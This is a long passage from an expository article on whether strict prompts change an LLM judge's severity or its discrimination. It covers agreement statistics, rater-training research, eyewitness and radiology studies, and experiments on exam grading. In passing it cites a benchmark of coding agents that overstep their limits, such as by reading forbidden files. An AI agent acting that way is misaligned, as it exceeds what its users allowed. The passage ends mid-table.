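Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Subtracting two points from every score changes neither. In Sunkavalli's audit, judges whose severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 all had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. A high correlation can also coexist with leniency. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, tested a judge that scored 100 chatbot conversations 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and still had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the reference. Uneven harshness, however, can affect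 correlation. If a prompt makes only the top score harder to get, Pearson correlation can change even if no two answers swap places. Spearman correlation changes only if the order or the ties change.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's scores and the reference, and signed bias is the average difference with its sign kept:

MAE = average of |judge − reference|

bias = average of (judge − reference)

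*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a comparison of locally run judges with human raters, reports both. The harsh judge has an MAE of 2 and a bias of −2, so its whole error is an offset that adding two points to each score would remove. By MAE alone, it ranks last of the three judges, below one that does not discriminate at all. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns that a judge can have a low average error and still fail to tell good work from poor.

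### Two intraclass correlations and two kappas

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the answer, an effect of the rater and random error. It estimates how much of the variance comes from real differences between the answers. The absolute-agreement version counts differences between the raters' averages as unwanted variance, while the consistency version ignores them. For n answers and k raters,

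consistency ICC = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + (k − 1)MSₑ)

absolute-agreement ICC = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + (k − 1)MSₑ + (k/n)(MSᵣ − MSₑ))

The three mean squares come from an analysis of variance and measure variation between answers (MSᵢ), variation between raters (MSᵣ) and the remaining variation (MSₑ). *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute-agreement ICC because Pearson correlation ignores shifts in calibration. For the harsh judge and the human reference, MSᵢ is 5, MSᵣ is 10 and MSₑ is 0. The consistency ICC is therefore 5/5, or 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 5/(5 + 0.4 × 10), or 0.56.

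The gap between the two values is more informative than either alone. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that a consistency ICC above the absolute ICC indicates a systematic bias, and recommends reporting both when this happens. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that the consistency ICC suits rankings and the absolute ICC suits fixed cutoffs. The consistency ICC also falls when a judge compresses the scale. A judge that gave the five answers 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 would have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the reference but a consistency ICC of only 0.80.

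Cohen's kappa starts from the share of identical scores, Pₒ, and corrects it for the share expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Chance here means that the raters keep their usual score frequencies but assign the scores at random. Ordinary kappa counts small and large disagreements the same, so the harsh judge, which never matches the reference exactly, gets −0.14. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference to the average squared difference expected by chance. For the harsh judge, these averages are 4 and 8, which gives 0.50.

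Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it calculates the expected disagreement from all raters' pooled scores. It handles missing scores and more than two raters, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between scores. With squared distances, alpha is 0.40 for the harsh judge.

### Agreement that only follows the average

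Now suppose the judge starts out lenient and gives the five answers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Its weighted kappa is 0.50. A harsher prompt lowers each score by two points, so the judge matches the reference exactly and kappa rises to 1. A still harsher prompt lowers each score by two more, which produces the harsh judge in the table, and kappa returns to 0.50. Pairwise accuracy is 1 throughout. Kappa changed only because the judge's average score moved towards the reference average and then away from it.

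Agreement can rise while discrimination gets worse. If the new prompt had turned the lenient judge into the erratic one, weighted kappa would have risen from 0.50 to 0.80 and MAE would have fallen from 2 to 0.8, while pairwise accuracy dropped from 1 to 0.80. A strict prompt that reduces an exam judge's average error may therefore have improved its discrimination, corrected its leniency, or corrected enough leniency to outweigh a loss of discrimination.

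No single statistic can separate these cases. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports correlations, MAE and a kappa at the pass mark, on the grounds that each detects a failure the others miss. It also reports how well the human graders agree with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect from the judge.

### When one verdict is rare

For pass/fail verdicts, kappa also depends on the share of test answers that are good. The neutral and strict prompts from the signal detection example have the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.5). The neutral prompt passes 90% of good answers and 41% of bad ones, and the strict prompt passes 60% and 11%.

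| Share of good answers in the test | Kappa, neutral prompt | Kappa, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.39 |

A developer would conclude that strictness had ruined the judge if most of the test answers were good, but that it had doubled the judge's agreement with people if most were bad.

When one verdict is very rare, kappa can collapse altogether. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* supplies a current example.

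In a 2026 benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human raters on forbidden file reading. On two rare kinds of violation, its kappa was −0.01 and −0.02, although the judge and humans gave the same verdict in most cases. Krippendorff's alpha can also be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside both statistics.

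Raw agreement has the opposite fault, because a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time if 95% of the answers are good. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on a popular benchmark and found that about 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that gap. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and the paper's agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

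Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, discuss a second oddity. Suppose people pass 60 of 100 answers. One prompt passes 70 and a harsher one passes 30, and each agrees with the people on 60 verdicts. Kappa is 0.13 for the first prompt and 0.26 for the harsher one, even though the harsher prompt's pass rate is further from the human rate. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the general rule that, at equal observed agreement, kappa is lower for judges who use the verdicts at similar rates. The result is less surprising if the human verdicts are the reference, because the harsher prompt separates good answers from bad ones better. It passes 42% of the good answers and 12.5% of the bad ones, while the other prompt passes 75% and 62.5%.

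That comparison uses Youden's J, the share of good answers passed minus the share of bad answers passed. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J, or the equivalent balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, because neither depends on how common each verdict is. The paper also shows that if one model produces good answers 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.6 will report an average difference of 6 points.

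J still depends on severity. With d′ fixed at 1.5, J is 0.55 for a balanced criterion, 0.49 for the strict prompt and 0.21 if the criterion rises to 1.5. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, two judges that checked for safety violations had J values of 0.61 and 0.49. If the evidence has the same spread in both classes, their d′ values are 1.7 and 1.6, and about two thirds of the gap in J comes from the second judge's cutoff.

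### Repeatable but wrong

A judge that gives every answer a 6 is perfectly repeatable, so identical scores from two runs don't show that a judge is good, though developers sometimes treat them as a sign of quality. Norman and colleagues found a less extreme case in two widely used models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the task was to choose the better of two answers. Both models had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but the two models' rates were 19 and 13 percentage points away from half. Averaging repeated calls does not remove this kind of bias.

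Internal consistency statistics are no better a substitute for labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. A standard reliability coefficient, KR-20, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

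The cause is range restriction, which also affects correlations and ICCs. If the answers' true scores have a variance of 4 and the judge's random error has a variance of 1, the ICC is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. On a set of more similar answers, with a true-score variance of 1, the same judge's ICC is 0.50. Zhu therefore objects to a rule of thumb in Choi and colleagues' paper that any model with a reliability under 0.7 is unfit for judging.

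### Preparing the test

A test of a prompt change needs a set of labeled answers and scores for them from both prompts. The answers should resemble those the judge will score in use, with several for each task. Neither prompt can show much discrimination if the answers are all alike, and both will look excellent if half of the answers are deliberately terrible.

The developer should not choose the test answers from the old prompt's known mistakes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of passing on any one call, and the developer includes it because it wrongly passed once. It has a 70% chance of failing the next call, even if the prompt has not changed. This is regression to the mean, and it makes any new prompt seem to fix the old prompt's errors.

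The reference labels must come from people or checks that are independent of both prompts. If people label the answers using the new rubric, the new prompt may agree with them more often only because it uses the same wording. At least some answers should have two independent labels so that the developer can estimate the noise in the reference. The developer can also test fairly whether a prompt treats strong and weak answers differently by using one label to sort the answers and the other to measure the error.

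The judge then scores every answer several times under each prompt, with the same model version and settings. One call is not enough because scores can vary between calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), random variation over 50 trials accounted for 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's. Averaging five calls would cut the first figure to about 13%. If the judge will score each answer only once in use, the developer should calculate each statistic separately for each call, then average the statistics. Averaging the scores first would remove noise and break ties that the single scores will have.

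### Comparing answers within each task

For each task, the developer calculates pairwise accuracy over all pairs of answers with different reference labels, then averages the results across tasks. When the labels are only good or bad, a task's pairwise accuracy is its AUC.

Pooling answers across tasks can give a very different pairwise accuracy from comparing answers only within each task. Suppose the reference scores are 9 and 7 for two answers to an easy task and 5 and 3 for two answers to a hard one. A judge gives both easy answers an 8 and both hard answers a 4. If a tie counts as half correct, the judge's pooled accuracy is 0.83, because it gets all four comparisons across tasks right. Its accuracy within tasks is 0.50, the same as guessing.

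In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found this pattern in GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot tasks. The scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could use a scale from 0 to 100 but gave only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs were tied. When the two scores in a pair differed, they ranked the pair correctly 68% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct lowers the accuracy to 55%. A developer who drops ties will therefore overrate a strict prompt that separates only the obvious cases and gives everything else a 1.

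Some ties are correct. Before testing stricter judge prompts, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, had two people compare the answers in each pair. In one set of 100 pairs, both people preferred the same answer in 91, so a tie on those pairs misses a real difference. In another set of 100, they agreed that the intended answer was better in only one pair, so a tie was usually reasonable.

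### Recalibrating the old prompt

The next step tests whether an arithmetic correction to the old prompt's scores can make them match the new prompt's. The developer splits the tasks in half, fits a correction from each prompt's scores to the reference on the first half, and measures the remaining error on the second. Fitting and testing on the same answers would make a flexible correction look more accurate than it is, because it can fit noise.

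The simplest correction is an offset, which adds the same number to every score. A linear correction can also stretch or compress the scale. A monotone map can replace the scores with any others that keep their order or merge neighbours, so it can undo uneven changes in the category thresholds. It cannot separate answers that the judge has tied, or reverse a wrong order. Adding two points removes the harsh judge's error completely. For the erratic judge, the least-squares monotone map lowers the MAE from 0.8 to 0.4, but only by merging the two pairs that the judge had put in the wrong order.

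If the old prompt with an offset does as well on the second half as the new prompt with an offset, the new wording has done no more than shifting the old scores by a constant would. If the new prompt's advantage survives the offsets but disappears when both sets of scores are corrected with a linear or monotone map, the new prompt improved how the judge used the scale but not how it ordered the answers.

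Noise in a judge's scores can lower the slope of the fitted line, so a slope below 1 does not show that the judge exaggerates differences. The erratic judge's scores are exactly as spread out as the reference scores, but its slope is 0.8 because its scores are noisy. The correction therefore pulls its high scores down and its low scores up, which is regression to the mean again.

### Equal pass rates and uncertainty

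If the judge filters answers, the developer should also compare the prompts with cutoffs set so that each passes the same number of answers. In the signal detection example, with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the neutral prompt passes about 66% of all answers and the strict prompt 36%. Raising the neutral prompt's cutoff until it also passes 36% gives exactly the strict prompt's results: 60% of good answers and 11% of bad ones. The example's more discriminating prompt, with a d′ of 2.5, would pass about 69% of good answers and 2% of bad ones at the same overall pass rate.

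This comparison needs a score for each answer. If the judge gives only pass/fail verdicts, the developer can run it several times on each answer and use the share of passes as the score. If many answers tie at the cutoff, the developer can pass a random selection of them to reach the required pass rate, and should handle ties the same way for both prompts.

The last step estimates how much the results could vary by chance. A bootstrap draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all answers and calls for each drawn task, and recalculates the difference between the prompts. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

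Resampling individual answers would make the interval too narrow, because answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhu's judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts. The interval for its error rate is about 3.7% to 5.7% if the verdicts are treated as independent, but 2.6% to 6.9% if the 13 questions are resampled. Rao and Callison-Burch faced the same problem when they added five graded examples to a judge prompt for chemistry answers. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts, with 54 verdicts improving and 32 getting worse. The gain would be significant under a simple test, but they treated it as descriptive because several verdicts concerned the same student's answer.

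### Reading the result

| Measure, new prompt against old | Severity only | Better discrimination | Floor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Lower | Lower, equal or higher | Much lower |
| Pairwise accuracy within tasks | Unchanged | Higher | Lower |
| Ties | About as many | Few that hide real differences | Many more, at the lowest score |
| Error after a monotone map | Unchanged | Lower | Higher |
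| Good answers passed at equal pass rates | Unchanged | More | Fewer where the cutoff falls among tied answers |

The developer should decide beforehand what difference in discrimination would be too small to matter, and conclude that only severity changed if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough, since a small test will produce one for almost any prompt. Sunkavalli set a margin of 0.02 in weighted kappa when testing whether new model versions agreed with people as closely as old ones did.

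A prompt can also improve discrimination in one part of the scale and worsen it in another. A strict rubric might separate excellent answers from good ones but give every mediocre or bad answer a 1, and the gain and loss could cancel out in the average pairwise accuracy. Calculating accuracy separately for pairs near the top and pairs near the bottom would reveal this. Such a prompt could be acceptable to a developer who keeps only the best of several answers, but not to one who needs to tell weak answers from worthless ones.

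## Experiments on human raters and decision-makers

Psychologists told people to rate less generously long before anyone put the same instruction in a judge prompt. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes a 1948 program in which a trainer explained leniency and halo (giving a person similar scores on every criterion because of one general impression) and told raters to avoid both. Such training usually changed ratings in the intended direction, but only three studies of it published before 1981 measured accuracy, and none found an improvement.

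### Cronbach's four components

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that a rater can be inaccurate in four separate ways. Suppose a rater scores several people on several criteria, and we compare those scores with target scores, usually the average ratings of experts. Let x be the rater's score and t the target score for person i on criterion j. A bar marks an average, so x̄ᵢ is the rater's average for person i, x̄ⱼ is the rater's average for criterion j, and x̄ is the average of all the rater's scores.

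elevation = (x̄ − t̄)²

differential elevation = average over people of [(x̄ᵢ − x̄) − (t̄ᵢ − t̄)]²

stereotype accuracy = average over criteria of [(x̄ⱼ − x̄) − (t̄ⱼ − t̄)]²

differential accuracy = average over all scores of [(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ + x̄) − (tᵢⱼ − t̄ᵢ − t̄ⱼ + t̄)]²

The four components add up to the mean squared difference between the ratings and the targets. Despite their names, they measure error, so 0 is the best value. The table shows them for two essays, each scored for content and grammar.

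| Rater | Essay A (content, grammar) | Essay B (content, grammar) | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8, 8 | 2, 6 | | | | |
| Lenient | 10, 10 | 4, 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 7, 7 | 1, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halo | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compressed | 7, 7 | 3, 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Elevation corresponds to severity, although squaring it hides whether the rater was too harsh or too lenient. Differential elevation shows how well the rater captured differences in overall quality between people, so it is the closest of the four to discrimination. Stereotype accuracy shows how well the rater captured the average for each criterion. A rater who is harsh on grammar and lenient on content does badly here, so stereotype accuracy is better understood as severity that varies by criterion. Differential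 accuracy is a finer kind of discrimination, the ability to see that one person is strong on content and another on grammar.

The match with discrimination is imperfect because Cronbach's components measure distances. The compressed rater puts the essays in the right order, and simple rescaling would recover the overall difference between them, yet this rater has an error of 1 on differential elevation. Many researchers instead used a measure by Walter Borman, confusingly also called differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores for several people on one criterion with the target scores. Stamoulis reports the objection that a correlation doesn't measure accuracy because it is insensitive to the distance between ratings and targets, but that insensitivity makes it useful for separating severity from discrimination.

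### Warning raters against leniency

Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, describes a 1978 experiment on rater error training by John Bernardin. Bernardin randomly assigned 80 students to an hour of training, five minutes of it or none. The trained students learned definitions of leniency, halo and central tendency, looked at graphs of each pattern and practised recognizing them. All the students then rated their college instructors. Those with an hour of training showed fewer of these patterns than the other two groups. Bernardin had no target scores to check the ratings against, and wrote that researchers could "only assume" that ratings with fewer errors were more valid.

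Bernardin and Pence tested the assumption in 1980. They randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to three groups. One received error training about leniency and halo, another discussed the criteria and examples of high, medium and low performance on each, and a control group received no training. All the students rated two instructors on 13 criteria using a seven-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of an independent group of raters.

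The students who received error training were less lenient and showed less halo, as intended. But their ratings were significantly less accurate than those of both other groups, including the students with no training. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had taught a new response set, a habit of giving lower scores and varying them more between criteria, whatever the instructor was like. Bernardin and Buckley later added that the purpose of error training is obvious to participants, so they may give the ratings they think the experimenter wants.

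This experiment is the classic evidence that warnings against leniency can backfire, but it does not show that the warnings reduced discrimination. It measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, which mixes all four of Cronbach's components. Suppose a student's ratings are all 0.3 points above the target without training and all 0.6 points below it with training. The error doubles, but only severity has changed, and the differences between instructors are exactly right both times. Students also rated only two instructors, so the experiment could reveal little about how well they told good instructors from bad ones. And because the training covered halo as well as leniency, the warning about halo may have caused some or all of the added error. If the best instructors really are good at most things, students who make themselves give an instructor different scores for different qualities will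 introduce errors.

Other experiments provide better evidence about discrimination. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 123 students rate videotaped actors following scripts written to show known levels of performance. Half of the experimental groups received error training with practice and discussion. The training reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs in the videos, and did not improve accuracy. Borman used his correlational measure of accuracy, which reflects discrimination and would not have detected a useful correction of leniency. Stamoulis also reports a 1988 study by Hedge and Kavanagh in which university supervisors' correlational accuracy fell after error training, a drop that a uniform shift towards lower scores cannot cause.

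Error training did improve one kind of accuracy. *Rater Training and Rating Accuracy* (Stamoulis and Hauenstein, 1993) used Cronbach's components to compare four groups: one with error training, one with training in shared standards, one with training that controlled for the structural features these two programs share, and a plain control group. The raters with error training were the most accurate on elevation. Stamoulis had predicted this in his earlier thesis, reasoning that most raters start out too lenient, so a habit of scoring lower moves their average towards the target. Those trained in shared standards had the best stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy, while all four groups improved on differential elevation. A warning against leniency can therefore correct a rater's average without helping the rater see which people did well at what.

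Even among raters who receive no special instruction, low leniency is a poor sign of accuracy. Murphy and Balzer, in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and correlated measures of leniency, halo and range restriction with Cronbach's four components of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05. They looked for conditions under which the error measures might track accuracy more closely, found none, and recommended against using them as indirect signs of accuracy.

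### Teaching a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training is meant to improve accuracy directly. The trainer defines each criterion, describes the behavior that deserves a high, middling or low score, and has the raters practise on examples. Raters then learn the correct scores and the reasons for them. The nearest equivalent for an LLM judge is a rubric with worked examples.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested this approach, which she called accuracy training, against error training, which warns raters about rating errors. She randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, error training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped managers. She measured accuracy both as distance from the target scores and by Borman's correlation. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient, though it included no instruction to score lower.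 Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who received both kinds were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone.

The training also has to fit the form of the rating. Pulakos (1984) ran a second experiment, reported in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, in which 144 students each used one of two forms. On one, they rated how effective a manager was on each of five criteria, using a scale with descriptions of behavior attached to its points. On the other, they recorded how many times the manager had done each of 24 specific things. Some students had learned what effective behavior looks like, some had memorized the behaviors and practised counting them, and some had no relevant training. On the effectiveness form, the students who had studied effectiveness were the most accurate,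 followed by those who had practised counting. On the counting form, only practice in counting improved accuracy.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of 29 studies of rater training. They found that frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by d = 0.83. This d is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between raters, and is unrelated to the d′ of signal detection theory. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* reports a d of 0.77 for observation training, which teaches raters to notice and remember specific behavior.

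*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and found a smaller effect of 0.50, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. Both figures combine different measures of accuracy, some of which include elevation, so neither is a pure estimate of improved discrimination. But Roch and colleagues also found that Borman's correlation was among the measures that improved most. A change in overall severity does not affect that correlation, so frame-of-reference training must have done more than correct the raters' averages.

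It is less clear which part of the training produces the improvement. Stamoulis points out that in several early experiments only the frame-of-reference group practised and received feedback, and that in two of them its sessions were also longer than the comparison groups'. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a later thesis from the same university, added a control group that received numerical feedback on its accuracy but no lecture on standards. The feedback alone seemed to improve some kinds of accuracy.

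The method also doesn't work every time. In the experiment by Bernardin and Pence, one group discussed examples but did not practise on them or receive feedback. It was more accurate than the group with error training but no more accurate than the group with no training. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of examiner training in the health professions, includes a more troubling case. In 2014 Weitz and colleagues recruited 21 physicians to score videos of 242 medical students performing a physical examination. Some first attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four recordings of varying quality and discussed them. The trained physicians were more stringent than the others but no more accurate when measured against an expert panel.

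Raczynski describes a 1998 study by Sara Weigle in which 16 raters scored essays before and after studying and discussing examples. A many-facet Rasch analysis showed that the raters still differed in severity after the training but had become more consistent.

### Caution and memory in police line-ups

Eyewitness research went through a similar confusion between severity and discrimination. In a traditional line-up, the witness sees the suspect and several fillers, people known to be innocent, all at once. In a sequential line-up, the witness sees them one at a time and decides about each before seeing the next. *Improving Eyewitness Identifications from Lineups* (Lindsay and Wells, 1985) reports an experiment with a staged theft in which the sequential procedure cut false identifications from 43% to 17%, while correct identifications fell only from 58% to 50%. Later experiments also tended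 to find that it reduced both kinds of identification, and a number of US police departments adopted it.

Researchers usually summarized such results with the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. In the 1985 experiment it rose from 1.3 to 2.9. But this ratio normally rises whenever witnesses become more cautious, so a witness who almost never identified anybody would score best. In the signal detection example, the neutral and strict judge prompts have the same sensitivity, but the share of good answers passed divided by the share of bad ones passed is 2.2 for the neutral prompt and more than 5 for the strict one.

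Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, therefore compared whole ROC curves. They asked witnesses how confident they were and calculated the two identification rates at each level of confidence, from only the most certain identifications to all of them. In three experiments, the sequential procedure appeared worse at separating guilty suspects from innocent ones. Palmer and Brewer (2012) reached a milder conclusion after fitting a signal detection model to earlier experiments. In their analysis, sequential presentation made witnesses less inclined to choose someone but did not improve discrimination.

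In 2014 the US National Research Council reviewed the dispute in *Identifying the Culprit*. Its committee considered ROC analysis an improvement on a single diagnosticity ratio but thought it also had limits, and declined to recommend either procedure over the other.

Gary Wells and his colleagues replied that the curves do not measure how well witnesses recognize a face. Police know that the fillers are innocent, so picking one is a harmless mistake, and the analysis counts it together with picking nobody. A procedure can therefore produce a higher curve by shifting mistaken choices from an innocent suspect to the fillers, even if the witnesses remember no better. Wixted and Mickes answered that police need to know which procedure best separates guilty suspects from innocent ones, and that the curve measures exactly this, whatever the psychological cause. The two sides disagreed partly because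 Wells and his colleagues were discussing the witness's discrimination, while Wixted and Mickes were discussing that of the whole procedure. The same distinction applies to an LLM judge and the data filter it is part of.

The sequential procedure may have made witnesses in the 1985 experiment more accurate, not only more cautious, since Youden's J rose from 0.15 to 0.33. However, the ROC studies show that the evidence behind the general claim could not separate greater accuracy from greater caution, and that the accuracy advantage disappeared or reversed when researchers used a method that could.

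### Radiologists who differ in skill and threshold

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied how radiologists in the US veterans' health system diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. The labels were incomplete, unlike in the line-up experiments, where researchers knew who was guilty. Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others. Economists had usually attributed such differences to preferences, which correspond to severity in judges. They assumed that everyone reads the evidence equally well but some people demand more of it before they act.

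That explanation can be tested. The system assigned patients to the radiologists on duty more or less at random, so each radiologist should see about the same share of patients with pneumonia. If the radiologists were equally skilled, they would lie on a single ROC curve, and those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. One radiologist diagnoses it in 10% of patients and misses it in another 2%, while a second diagnoses it in 13% and misses it in another 3%. The first finds 8 of every 10 cases with 2 false alarms per 100 patients, while the second finds only 7 with 6 false alarms. No difference in caution can explain this, so the second must be less skilled.

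Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found this pattern in the real data. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, counting a case as missed if a patient without an initial diagnosis received one soon afterwards. Using a statistical model, they attributed 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates to skill. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how radiologists form their impressions, but the pattern alone rules out equal skill.

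The model also explains why skill and threshold go together. Missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so a radiologist who cannot read the images well does best by diagnosing more patients. Signal detection theory gives the general rule. If β is the total cost of passing all the bad answers divided by the total cost of failing all the good ones, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

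c = ln β / d′

Suppose β is 3 because a developer worries mainly about bad answers that pass. For a judge with a d′ of 2.5, the best criterion is 0.44, which passes 79% of good answers. For a judge with a d′ of 0.75, it is 1.46, which passes only 14%. A very severe judge may therefore discriminate badly but have a sensible cutoff for its ability. Forcing every judge to the same pass rate would not fix the poor discrimination. For the radiologists, the researchers likewise estimated that improving skill would do more good than imposing a uniform guideline.

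### From people to LLM judges

An instruction to be strict most resembles error training, since it describes the ratings the developer wants but not what a good answer looks like. Based on the human experiments, there is little reason to expect it to do more than lower scores, which is useful if the judge was too lenient and harmful otherwise. A rubric with examples resembles frame-of-reference training and is more likely to improve discrimination, although the results for physicians in the study by Weitz and colleagues show that it too may only raise severity.

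The size of these effects may not carry over to LLM judges. Most participants were students who watched a video once and then rated it partly from memory. Pulakos designed her training to address this difficulty, expecting raters who knew the criteria to notice and recall more of the relevant behavior. An LLM judge can refer to the whole answer as it scores, so it may gain less from that kind of help. It may also have learned common standards for essays or code from its training data, in which case a rubric would help mainly where the developer's standards are unusual. But developers train language models to follow instructions, so a judge might respond to a request for low scores even more readily than students who had guessed what the experimenter wanted.

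LLM judges are much easier to test than human raters. A person who has learned about leniency cannot unlearn it, so most of these experiments compared different people, with 24 to 27 in each group in the studies by Bernardin and Pence and by Pulakos. An LLM judge called separately for each answer carries nothing over between calls, so a developer can have the same judge score the same thousand answers with and without an instruction, and measure the instruction's effect far more precisely than the psychologists could.

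## Experiments that tell LLM judges to be strict or lenient

The largest experiment with strict and lenient instructions used real university exams. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark the same students' work under prompts that differed by only a few sentences, and compared the marks with human raters' marks. The strict prompt made nearly all the judges harsher, and some stopped distinguishing between students at all. It brought several judges closer to the human marks on one exam, but mostly because they had been too generous before.

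### Two exams and five instructions

The first exam was a practical test in computer vision, in which 570 students wrote code for three questions worth 35 points in total. The second, from a machine learning course at the same university, had 1,038 students and a maximum of about 65 points, including bonuses. Two human raters independently marked every student on both exams.

Each judge marked one question at a time. It received the student's code, the rubric, a reference solution and a breakdown of the points for each part. The researchers tested 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 7 to 480 billion parameters, and seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

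The versions of the judge prompt differed only in their opening. The neutral version was "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The strict version began "You are a HARSH teaching assistant," then told the judge to give the "MINIMUM defensible score" to work that was unfinished, faulty, or departed from the rubric. It ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The other three versions were called lenient, rigorous, and exacting. The last two asked for precision without telling the judge to withhold credit.

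The ban on partial credit was hard to apply because the judges could not run the code and the researchers had removed all program output from the submissions. A judge had to guess from the text whether the code worked.

The main measure was the mean absolute error (MAE) between the judge's total for a student and the average of the two raters' totals. The two raters differed by an average of 2.61 points on the first exam and 5.13 on the second. Comparing the judges' MAE with these differences slightly favours the judges, because averaging two raters cancels some of their noise.

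### The first exam

Under the neutral prompt, the 17 open-weight models had errors between 2.85 and 7.49 points. The strict prompt increased every model's error, and 14 of them reached 8 points or more, the researchers' cutoff for unusable marking. That cutoff, about three times the human benchmark, is arbitrary, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was below it by only 0.08 points. But many models were far above it. The error of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rose from 3.51 to 24.52 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave practically every student 0, which produces an error of 26 points because the average student had earned about 26.

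Error did not reliably grow less in larger models. The correlation between a model's size and the factor by which its error grew was −0.21, which could easily be due to chance. The two largest models stayed below the cutoff, but both were from the Qwen family, so their size may not be the reason.

The rigorous and exacting prompts did much less damage. Of the 13 open-weight models that received them, two crossed the cutoff under each.

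### The sentences that did the damage

To find the cause, Habibullah and colleagues first kept the two credit-withholding sentences and replaced "HARSH" with "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or "FAIR". For each of five models, the error varied by at most 2.15 points across these three words, and no word was consistently the worst. Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25.05 when prompted as a "FAIR" teaching assistant. When they instead added "harsh" to the neutral prompt, each model's error rose by less than one point.

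They then kept the harsh opening and added the other two sentences separately and together.

| MAE on the first exam | Neutral | Harsh opening only | Plus minimum score | Plus no partial credit | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
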